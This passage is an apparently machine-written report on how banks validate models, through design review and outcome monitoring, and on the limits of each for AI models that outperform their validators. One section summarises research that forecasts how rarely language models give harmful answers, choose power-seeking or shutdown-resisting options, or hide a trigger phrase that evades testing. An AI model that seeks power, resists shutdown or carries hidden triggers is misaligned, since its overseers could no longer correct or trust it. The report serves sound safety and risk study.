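# Conceptual soundness and outcome monitoring as ways to validate models that exceed their validators' expertise

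## What are the two ways in which banks validate a model?

In model validation, people who did not build a quantitative model, called validators, check whether it is fit for its intended use. Banks do this unusually formally because they rely on models to decide who gets a loan, value securities, spot fraud, and work out how much capital to hold against losses. Validators have two broad ways to check a model. One is to study how it works and judge whether its design makes sense. The other is to track its predictions and compare them with what happens.

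Both methods developed around models that a competent specialist could read from end to end. The builders of some AI systems cannot fully explain how those systems reach their answers, and in a growing number of fields those answers are better than a human checker's. As the gap in expertise widens, it matters which of the two checks fails first and whether AI research can make up for the loss. Bank supervisors' vocabulary applies well to these systems, although the supervisors did not have them in mind when they wrote their rules of good practice.

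### Models, model risk and independence

In the United States, that vocabulary comes mainly from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the document SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number; its OCC number is 2011-12. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model takes in data and assumptions, processes them, and reports the result in a form that a manager can use. The inputs may rest partly on expert judgment, as long as the output is a number.

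Model risk is the potential harm from acting on a wrong model or misusing a sound one. A wrong model has an error somewhere between its theory and its computer code. A sound model can still do damage if someone applies it where its assumptions do not hold, such as to a new product or to an old product after customers have changed their habits. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, groups misunderstanding a model's limits with misuse. The risk grows with the model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, how widely the bank uses it, and how much money depends on the result.

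Validation is independent because the people closest to a model have reasons to like it. Developers have their own work to defend. The Federal Reserve and OCC point out that users seldom dispute a result that favours them, and may think a model safe simply because decisions based on it have turned out well. The agencies therefore generally want validation done by staff who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the outcome of the validation. Developers may still do some of the validation work, since they often know the model best, provided that an independent party reviews that work critically and runs further checks.

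### Three elements, two kinds of check

The agencies divide validation into three core elements:

- **Evaluation of conceptual soundness** is an assessment of a model's design and construction: the theory behind it, the assumptions, the choice of variables, the data and the mathematics. The validator reads the developers' documentation, asks what evidence supports each choice, and compares the choices with published research and with what other firms do.
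- **Ongoing monitoring** begins when the model enters use. The validator confirms that the bank has installed the model correctly and uses it as intended, and that it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis** is a comparison of the model's outputs with what actually happened.

In this report, "design review" means the evaluation of conceptual soundness, and "outcome monitoring" means ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis together. The last two belong together because validators use both to judge a model by how it performs, without needing an account of why it works. Design review gives validators reasons to expect that a model will work, while outcome monitoring gives them a record of whether it has. The division is not exact, because validators run some tests, such as sensitivity analysis, both before and after a model enters use, and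 because benchmarking, a standard monitoring tool, does not require outcomes.

### One credit-default model, step by step

A bank that issues credit cards may use a model to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) covers how banks build and check such models. It is a chapter in a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US deposit insurer, and its text dates from March 2007.

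The developers start with a sample of past accounts and sort them into good and bad. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" typically means a payment 90 days or more overdue, a loan the bank has written off, or something similar. A normal sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned down. The developers may begin with hundreds of facts about each person, from which they keep the few that best separate good from bad. Statistical software then works out how much weight each fact deserves. A common form for the result is the logistic formula

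p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

where p is the predicted probability of default, the x's are facts about the applicant (the share of the credit limit in use, the number of late payments) and the b's are the weights. A scorecard presents much the same information as points that a clerk could add up by hand. Applicants below a cut-off score do not get a card. The whole model fits on a page, and the validator's work begins with that page.

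The validator asks why each variable is in the model. Some variables are easy to justify. For example, a person who has already borrowed up to her limit has little credit left to draw on if her income drops. Others need more argument, such as the time an applicant has spent at her present address. If a variable separates good borrowers from bad in the sample but has no plausible connection with repayment, the pattern may be a coincidence and may not last. The validator also checks that the developers have left out anything the law forbids lenders to use, such as race.

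**Assumptions.** Developers who use the formula above assume that each extra late payment multiplies the odds of default by the same amount, whether it is the second or the tenth. They also make a less visible assumption about applicants the bank turned down. These applicants never got a card and so have no repayment record, so the developers estimate how they would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Banks do this because, as the FDIC notes, it would cost too much to improve a model by lending to people they would otherwise refuse. The bank's repayment records cannot confirm the estimate, so a validator has to judge it by reasoning, and an error could go undetected for as long as the bank keeps refusing the same sort of applicant.

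**Data.** Validators next check whether the sample resembles the people to whom the bank will apply the model. The FDIC warns lenders against using a model developed only on prime borrowers, those with good credit histories, to judge subprime ones, because the two groups behave very differently. A sample from years of low unemployment raises a similar worry.

In **sensitivity analysis**, the validator changes the inputs slightly and watches the output. Suppose the model gives a default probability of 4 per cent for an applicant who uses 40 per cent of her credit limit. The validator changes 40 to 41 and leaves everything else alone. A rise to 4.1 per cent would be unremarkable, but a rise to 9 per cent would suggest that something is wrong. The developers may, for example, have sorted credit use into bands and placed a boundary badly between 40 and 41. Changing several inputs together can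 expose unintended interactions, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops being usable. The arithmetic is trivial, but knowing what response to expect is hard and depends on the validator's understanding of borrowers.

If the model passes, the bank starts using it and begins outcome monitoring. Part of this monitoring, which the agencies call process verification, checks that the data are still accurate and complete and that no one has changed the code without approval. The rest checks the model's performance.

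In **benchmarking**, the validator compares the model's outputs with those of another model or data source. (AI companies use the term differently, for the tests on which they compare their products.) For example, a validator can compare a credit model's outputs with a credit bureau's scores for the same applicants. This is fast because the validator need not wait for anyone to default. But the benchmark is only another prediction, so when the two disagree, either may be wrong, or they may draw on different data. Agreement counts in the model's favour, but the Federal Reserve and OCC caution against taking too much comfort from it.

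Validators track overrides, which are cases where a person sets aside the model's output, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whose score falls below the cut-off. If these applicants repay better than their scores implied, the loan officers are noticing something the scorecard leaves out, and the bank should probably rebuild the scorecard. A high rate of overrides is also a warning. This test is inexpensive and informative, but it requires staff whose judgment can beat the model in at least some cases.

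Finally, the validator **back-tests** the model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. If the model gave 10,000 cardholders an average default probability of 3 per cent, the bank should see about 300 defaults. If it sees 450, the validator looks for the cause, which could be a missing variable, a wrong assumption about how the variables combine, or bad luck. Developers will already have tested the model on a holdout sample, which is data they set aside from the original set. The agencies do not accept this as a substitute for back-testing, because the holdout sample comes from the same period as the rest of the data and so cannot show whether conditions have changed since.

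Back-testing is slow. The FICO score, which the FDIC describes as the standard credit bureau score, ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months, so a full test of one set of forecasts takes two years. In the meantime, banks use early-warning measures that start soon after the model launches, along with cruder checks. For example, the FDIC suggests that examiners check whether the rate of late payment rises steadily from the safest score band to the riskiest.

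In this example, each kind of check makes up for weaknesses in the other. Design review takes place before the first loan, when there are no outcomes yet, and it can examine matters such as reject inference that the outcomes may never test. Back-testing catches problems the reviewers did not think of, and it can show that a model performs badly even though its design looked flawless. But back-testing has to wait for outcomes, and the Federal Reserve and OCC observe that a bank can make costly decisions before any decline in a model's performance becomes visible. They add that risk estimates tend to become too optimistic in good times, when the data contain little sign of stress.

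### Effective challenge and its three conditions

These activities are worth little if the people who carry them out cannot or will not find fault. The agencies therefore build SR 11-7 around a principle they call effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on a quick approval, competence if they do not understand the statistics or the business, and influence if nobody has to act on their damning report.

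A bank can give validators incentives and influence by changing how it pays them, whom they report to, and whether they can block a model. But it can hire competence, or expertise, only if someone already has it, a limit that did not matter much in 2011. The agencies let a bank bring in outside specialists when its own staff fall short, but they still expect someone inside the bank to be able to understand and evaluate the specialists' findings. They also want documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates and what it assumes. All of this assumes that someone can understand the model well enough to write that explanation.

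SR 11-7 addresses one kind of model that validators cannot see into. Banks buy many models from vendors, who may keep the code and formulas secret. The agencies still want developmental evidence and test results from the vendor, but they accept that a bank with less access to the design may have to rely more on the model's behaviour. The bank can use sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and the agencies expect it to monitor the model against its own outcomes. The comparison with AI is limited, because a vendor's staff could explain a secret credit score if they chose to.

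### What the 2026 guidance kept and changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is much shorter and less demanding of banks. It keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the components of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, but rewords its conditions as expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about change. It calls the challengers "objective experts" instead of "objective, informed parties", which if anything puts more weight on expertise.

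Much of the rest of the new guidance is looser than SR 11-7. A method must now be "complex" to count as a model, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, treats this as a notable step back from structural independence. It also lists details that were dropped, including the passages on overrides, early-warning measures and specific benchmarking procedures. SR 11-7 no longer has official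 force, but it remains the fuller account of what validators do.

Two changes bear directly on models that exceed their validators' expertise. The first concerns conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Interpretability measures, which are techniques for finding out what inside a model drives its output, at least attempt to examine the design. Benchmarking only compares one model's results with another's. A bank could therefore benchmark a model and record that it had assessed conceptual soundness without examining any reason why the model should work. That may be a sensible concession to practice, but it means that part of what now passes for design review is a check on outputs.

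The second change, in a footnote, excludes two kinds of AI from SR 26-2: generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies' reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. The most developed account of model validation in American banking thus excludes the models that would be its hardest test. Banks must still control the excluded systems through their general risk management. The agencies also announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, in the bulletin that accompanied the new text, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Since November, examiners have had a separate framework, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems.

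### A model whose design is mostly learned

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners that the agency withdrew in April 2026, warned that conceptual soundness may be hard to evaluate for some AI models because their underlying theory and logic may not be transparent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an example.

Engineers begin by writing a program that defines a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The operations contain billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The engineers also assemble an enormous quantity of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then consists of one exercise, repeated across trillions of tokens. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The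 program compares this with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

The loss is about 1.6 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 if it gave a probability of 0.8. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to make the loss a little smaller, then moves them all slightly in that direction. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, then facts, and eventually something of how arguments and calculations proceed, because these all help it guess what comes next.

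In a second phase, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They first train it further on examples of good answers. Then they have it produce its own answers, which people, other models or automatic tests score, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Automatic tests suit tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Training on scored answers lets a model go beyond imitating what people have written, and it can learn to solve problems that its developers could not.

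A validator can review some of this in the traditional way, because people chose the network's structure, the training text and the scoring rules, and they can give reasons for their choices. But those choices explain very little of what a validator would want to know about a particular answer. Statistical software also set the weights in the credit model, but each weight belonged to a named variable, and a loan officer could say whether its size was reasonable. A single weight in a language model usually has no such meaning. The procedure that turns a question about a loan contract into an answer is spread across billions of numbers that no person wrote, so the validator has no written version of it to review.

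A language model can be both opaque and more expert than its validators, and these are separate problems. Validators might cope with an opaque model if they could recognise a bad answer, as a loan officer does when she overrides a score. If they could inspect a model's design and follow it step by step, they might cope with one that knows more than they do. SR 11-7 relies on the validator's competence both to judge whether a design makes sense and to know what a reasonable output looks like, so a model whose expertise exceeds the validator's raises questions about both kinds of validation.

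## What can a record of outcomes prove?

Outcome monitoring is appealing when a model exceeds its validators' expertise, because people who could never have made the model's forecasts can still count how many come true. In practice, outcomes may be missing, misjudged or changed by the act of testing, but we assume for now that every outcome is recorded and scored correctly. Even then, a validator can conclude only a limited amount from the record, because it is finite and comes from particular conditions.

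### The Basel back-test

Bank supervisors have worked out the first limit exactly for value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a bank's trading positions could lose. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 99 per cent coverage means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an exception. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, has banks with their own VaR models count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 on average, but luck moves the count around. If one day's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

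P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where p is the chance of an exception on any one day and C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250.

For a correct model p is 0.01, and the chance of a year with no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1 per cent. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. These add up to about 89 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 11 per cent that a correct model will produce five or more exceptions. If a model's true coverage is 98 per cent, large losses come twice as often as the bank believes. The chances of zero to four exceptions are then 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 per cent, or about 44 per cent in all. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would therefore reject about one correct model in nine and pass nearly half of the models that are wrong in this way.

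Moving the cut-off only exchanges one error for the other. With a cut-off of seven, the supervisor wrongly rejects just 1.4 per cent of correct models but accepts the 98 per cent model 76 per cent of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* concludes that no single threshold keeps both errors low, and divides the results into three zones instead. The middle zone is now officially amber, though older rules and some national rulebooks call it yellow. The chance that a model lands in each zone follows from the same formula:

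| True coverage | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Amber or yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A green result gives the supervisor little reason for concern. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. An amber result could come from a good model or a bad one, so the supervisor should ask the bank for more information before acting. Exceptions beyond the green zone also raise the capital the bank must hold, which the rules set by multiplying its VaR-type risk measure. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 is a 13 per cent increase, roughly enough to turn a risk measure that covers losses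 on 98 per cent of days into one that covers 99 per cent, if losses are normally distributed.

A year of perfectly recorded outcomes will usually reveal a model that understates the frequency of exceptions by a factor of five, but will often miss one that understates it by a factor of two. A longer record makes the test more reliable. With 1,000 days and a cut-off of 16 exceptions, the supervisor would reject a correct model about 5 per cent of the time and accept a model with 98 per cent coverage about 15 per cent of the time. But collecting that record takes four years, during which the bank's positions and markets change, so the older results no longer reflect its current business.

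Even here, someone has to decide what counts as the outcome. A trading desk's daily profit includes fees and the results of that day's trades, neither of which the VaR model is designed to predict. Fees can hide a loss that should have counted as an exception. The Basel Committee therefore has banks count exceptions twice, once with actual profits and once with the profits they would have made had they left the previous evening's positions unchanged, and use the higher count.

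### Forecasts that take years to test

The one-day horizon is a compromise. A bank may need weeks to sell a large position, and its capital has to cover losses over that time. The Basel Committee tests the one-day forecast instead of testing the longer one directly, because over several days the bank will have traded and will no longer hold the portfolio the forecast was about. Anyone who relies on the result for longer periods is assuming that a model that forecasts one day well will also forecast several weeks well.

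Lenders face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a credit model predicts default within two years, ten years of records contain only five non-overlapping periods. Each period may cover many thousands of borrowers, but they all lived through the same economy, so a validator can learn much less about the next recession from 10,000 borrowers than from 10,000 independent trials.

Banks use early-warning measures that can shorten the wait. A bank might compare the share of new customers who miss a payment in their first three months with the share among earlier customers. If it is twice as high among the new customers, the bank can suspect the model without waiting two years.

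But an early measure is useful only if it predicts the final outcome, and validators learn whether it does from past customers. Suppose the bank starts offering cards that charge no interest for the first year. Almost everyone pays on time while borrowing is free, so the early figures look excellent, but customers default in the second year. A validator who understands the product will foresee those defaults, but one who relies only on the early figures will not, even though the figures are accurate.

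### Failures too rare to count

VaR exceptions are at least common enough to count. Many of the failures that worry people about AI systems should almost never happen, and the typical test result is a clean sheet. What a clean sheet is worth follows from the formula above with k set to zero. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

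(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand such trials rule out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, but not lower rates.

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a validator therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. This may be feasible if a computer can mark the answers. If a specialist has to spend ten minutes on each, three million trials would take half a million hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Even with only one failure per million uses, a product that answers a billion questions a day would fail a thousand times daily.

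The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, so three million rewordings of one question are not enough. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes that firms give a language model the same prompt many times and estimate how often each answer comes up, for tasks such as classifying borrowers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in risk modelling at a Spanish bank and an insurer, acknowledge that rare answers may never appear in the sample, that the estimate applies only to the prompt and settings used, and that a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot verify that repeated runs are independent.

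Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted answer the request's elicitation probability (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A test that makes each request once will usually record a refusal whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. If testers measure the probability itself, they can see how close each request came to getting the unwanted answer.

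In a large deployment much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these are what the researchers try to forecast. They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with things like the worst flood in a century. It gives grounds to expect that, among the highest scores, the fraction S of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

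log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability. With 1,000 test requests, they can observe requests as rare as one in a thousand, and they extend the line to estimate the one-in-100,000 request that nobody has made yet.

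The researchers tested this method mostly on Anthropic models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method produced forecasts that were too low, which are the dangerous ones, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

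Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but not quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 full answers to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of when the worst request would succeed in more than half of its answers were right 75 per cent of the time. They also forecast how often models would pick answers that involved seeking power or resisting being switched off, again with fairly small errors. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves when it can act freely.

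This method improves on the rule of three, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, which attackers who study the model and adapt will violate. The second is that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while the step from a test set to a day of real use can be a millionfold. If a model misbehaves only when it meets a particular phrase, and the phrase is not in the test, there will be no near misses and the line will point towards zero risk. Counting outcomes will not settle whether a model could contain such a trigger, because that depends on how the model was built.

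### Equal scores, different models

More data from the same source would eventually solve the problem of small numbers, but it would not solve underspecification, which arises when many different models fit the available data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The standard treatment of the problem is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), whose simplest example is an epidemic.

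A textbook model of an epidemic has two unknowns. One is β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and the other is D, the number of days for which they stay infectious. If I is the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the whole population, then I changes each day by

β × (I/N) × S − I/D

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and the expression reduces to (β − 1/D) × I. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. For example, a growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Infections peak at 30 per cent of the population in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second. Scoring early forecasts cannot distinguish the two cases, because their early forecasts are the same. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can distinguish them, and D'Amour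 and colleagues point out that epidemiologists do use this kind of outside knowledge to constrain their models.

Nobody can write down equivalent neural networks so neatly, so the researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used to start training. On ordinary test photographs, all 50 models were right about 76 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread means that the models had learned different things, which the lower average alone would not show, since pixelated pictures may simply be hard. Results on the ordinary test were almost no help in predicting which models would do better on the pixelated copies.

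Medical models behaved in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again with different random starts. Two gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in the training data. In another experiment they built 1,000 models that predict pressure in the eye from a person's genes. All did about equally well on British people, but their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (the correlation was 0.135).

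The underspecification in the genetic models came from the data. The models were simple weighted sums that anyone could read, so underspecification is not a by-product of opacity. Genes that sit close together tend to be inherited together, so in one population a harmless variant can serve as a proxy for the one that matters. A reviewer with the right biological knowledge might be able to identify the causal variant, which was not possible from the British test results alone.

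These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more data generally do better under changed conditions. But the larger of their two image models showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on low-contrast ones. And if two models of any size give the same answers on every case in a record, that record cannot be a reason to prefer one of them.

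The researchers recommend stress tests, which are trials under deliberately altered conditions. These tests help if someone thinks of the right alteration. The team tested a new camera because they knew clinics use different cameras. When the model's expertise exceeds the tester's, the tester may have no reason to think of the changes that matter.

### When the simple model wins

The best evidence from banking suggests that validators should not rely on sound design and treat the record of outcomes as a supplement. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien 2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) uses the confidential daily VaR figures and trading results of six large American banks from 1998 to early 2000. The banks' models were the sort a design reviewer would approve of. They tracked tens of thousands of individual positions and linked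 them to several thousand interest rates, exchange rates and prices.

The results were poor. On average, losses exceeded VaR on less than 0.5% of days, so the banks were overstating their everyday risk. When losses did exceed VaR, the gap was sometimes wide, and almost all of these days fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt.

Berkowitz and O'Brien then built a rival that used no information about what the banks owned. It looked only at each bank's past daily profits and losses, and assumed that turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. In this kind of model, known as GARCH, the forecast of tomorrow's variance is

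σ²(tomorrow) = ω + θ × u²(today) + φ × σ²(today)

where u is the amount by which today's result differed from the forecast, and ω, θ and φ are numbers estimated from the past. VaR is then the expected profit minus 2.33 times σ. The rival hit its 1 per cent target on average. For five of the six banks it also gave a lower average VaR, which would mean less capital, while its worst misses were about as bad as those of the banks. When markets broke down in 1998 its VaR rose by 80 to 250 per cent at four of the five banks that had exceptions. The banks' own figures moved by between −20 and +30 per cent.

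Some of the banks' disadvantage was not their modellers' fault. Their models left out fee income, which the profit figures included, and regulators made them add up the risks of different businesses as if losses never offset each other. The formal statistical tests also didn't separate the two approaches clearly, since two years of rare events give such tests little power. Still, comparing both approaches with actual outcomes showed that the banks' models did no better than a benchmark made of a few lines of arithmetic. An expert could have read the banks' documentation for months and found good reasons for every component without discovering this.

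A follow-up, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), covers five large American banks from the early 2000s until after the financial crisis. Over the whole period, the exception rates of four of the five did not differ significantly from 1 per cent, so a validator who looked only at the total would have passed those four. But almost every exception came during the crisis. The models had been much too cautious before it and much too optimistic during it, and the two errors cancelled out in the total. The Basel formula treats days as independent, and a count of exceptions cannot show that they were clustered.

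GARCH again set the more accurate loss threshold, both before and during the crisis, but the banks' models were better at predicting how much the next day's profit or loss would swing. That fits with the data each kind of model uses. If a trader doubles a position this afternoon, a model built from positions can include the change tonight, while one built from past profits can't reflect it until the larger position produces gains or losses.

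### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan made such a change in January 2012, while traders in its Chief Investment Office were adding to a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default. The office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row, and on 30 January it switched to a new VaR model. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), the switch immediately appeared to halve the figure. The bank later abandoned the new model and recalculated. *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (Treasury & Risk, 2012) gives the average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one, and reports that the old model's figure had reached $186 million by the end of March. The trades eventually lost the bank about $6 billion.

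The U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the bank's new VaR model, argued that the old one overstated risk. Losses should have exceeded the old model's VaR on about five days in every hundred, but they had not done so once in the previous year. The statistical argument is hard to fault, because if days are independent, a correct 95 per cent model has about a three-in-a-million chance of going 250 days without such a loss. But the record was evidence about the portfolio the bank held that year, and the traders were now building a different one. It was also evidence only against the old model and did not support any particular replacement.

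A design review could have found plenty of reasons for concern. Hagan had never built a VaR model before, and he told Senate investigators that he felt rushed. According to his own description of the method, it would give higher figures than the old one. It generally gave figures about 20 per cent lower (other accounts report a larger drop), and he said he did not know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model. A reviewer who asked him to explain the gap would have had good reason to withhold approval.

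CFO, a trade publication for finance executives, reported from the bank's own inquiry that the calculation also ran on spreadsheets, which an internal group found "error prone". One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved the estimate of volatility, as the case-study site Forensic Legibility explains. Anyone who read the formula carefully could have caught the error before the model produced any forecasts.

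Outcomes would also have revealed an error of that size, but later. If profits follow a normal curve, halving a 95 per cent model's volatility estimate raises the rate of exceptions from one day in 20 to about one in five. A couple of months of trading would normally make the increase clear. The bank's reviewers did not wait for that evidence. According to Henrico Dolfing (2024), a consultant who writes about failed projects, they relied on limited back-testing and did not compare the new model's results with those of the old. The Senate investigators heard that JPMorgan usually ran two models side by side for several months.

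The JPMorgan case is weaker support for design review than it first appears, because the bank had a model review group and that group approved the model. Incentives partly explain the approval. The head of the trading operation planned to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital, by $13 billion, and expected $7 billion of that to come from model changes. Benchmarking the new model against the old one would also have signalled a problem without anyone reading a formula. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, found similar errors by running the same investment strategies through several software packages and investigating where the results disagreed. One package divided the user's commission rate by 100 without warning.

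Design review could have caught JPMorgan's division error sooner. The error was visible in the spreadsheet from the first day, and a competent person could have checked the calculation with school arithmetic.

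## What happens to design review when the reviewers know less than the model?

Reviewers of a large language model have no formula like JPMorgan's to check with a little arithmetic, and they may not know enough to tell whether the model's answers are right. Suppose a bank uses such a model to draft credit memos, which a loan committee reads before deciding whether to lend. The model takes in a company's accounts and outside research, and produces several pages on how much debt the company can carry.

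In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out what each check in SR 11-7 would involve for generative AI. They work at Wells Fargo, an American bank, though the views are their own. Most of their proposals are practical, but they leave out much of the work that a reviewer of credit scorecards is used to doing.

### From the scorecard to the language model

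A scorecard is based on a theory about why borrowers default. The theory behind a language model explains why adjusting its weights improves its prediction of the next word, but gives no reason to believe what the model writes in a memo about a company's debt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead have the validator review published research on the underlying model's strengths and weaknesses. This is sensible, but much of that research reports how the model performed for other people.

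A language model takes in whatever text it receives, and training determines which features of that text matter, so nobody chooses the variables. The reviewer can still check what the bank supplies, including the instructions, the accounts and the research. She can delete any mention of the owner's race, but she can't confirm that the model doesn't infer it from a name or an address. Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove bias from the training data, and recommend using other models to detect it in the outputs.

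Some of a language model's assumptions are still written down. The people who set it up chose whether to train it further on the bank's documents or only give it careful instructions, how much randomness to allow in its choice of words, and how to fit long documents within the amount of text it can read at once. They can defend those choices. But a scorecard also contains an explicit assumption about how much each extra late payment raises the odds of default. Nobody wrote down the language model's equivalent, which is whatever the network learned about late payments.

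The training data runs to petabytes, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test its integrity. The reviewer can therefore check only the bank's own data. She can check that the memos in the test sample resemble the ones the bank will need, that the people who marked them used the same standards, and that the sample contains no customers' personal details.

Developmental evidence for a scorecard includes the developers' notes on what they tried and rejected. A language model usually comes from an outside company that shares few such details. The bank can gather its own evidence, but someone has to mark each memo for accuracy and completeness, and the same request may produce a different memo next time. Having people mark enough memos costs too much, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest marking them automatically and checking the results against a sample that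 people have marked. The quality of the evidence then depends on how well those people can judge a memo.

Comparison with alternatives is the part of design review that holds up best when reviewers know less than the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to try simpler methods, such as software that copies a document's most important sentences instead of composing a summary. If the simple method does nearly as well, the bank has no good reason to accept the language model's complexity. If it does much worse, the bank has a reason to prefer the language model but still no explanation of why it works.

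Several of these checks are still classed under conceptual soundness, but they now test what the model produces. Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they discuss how to explain a generative model as a whole. They think this may require a new definition of explainability, and they suggest profiling the model's behaviour on well-chosen test questions, which would be useful but is outcome testing on a small scale.

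### Opacity, secrecy and expertise

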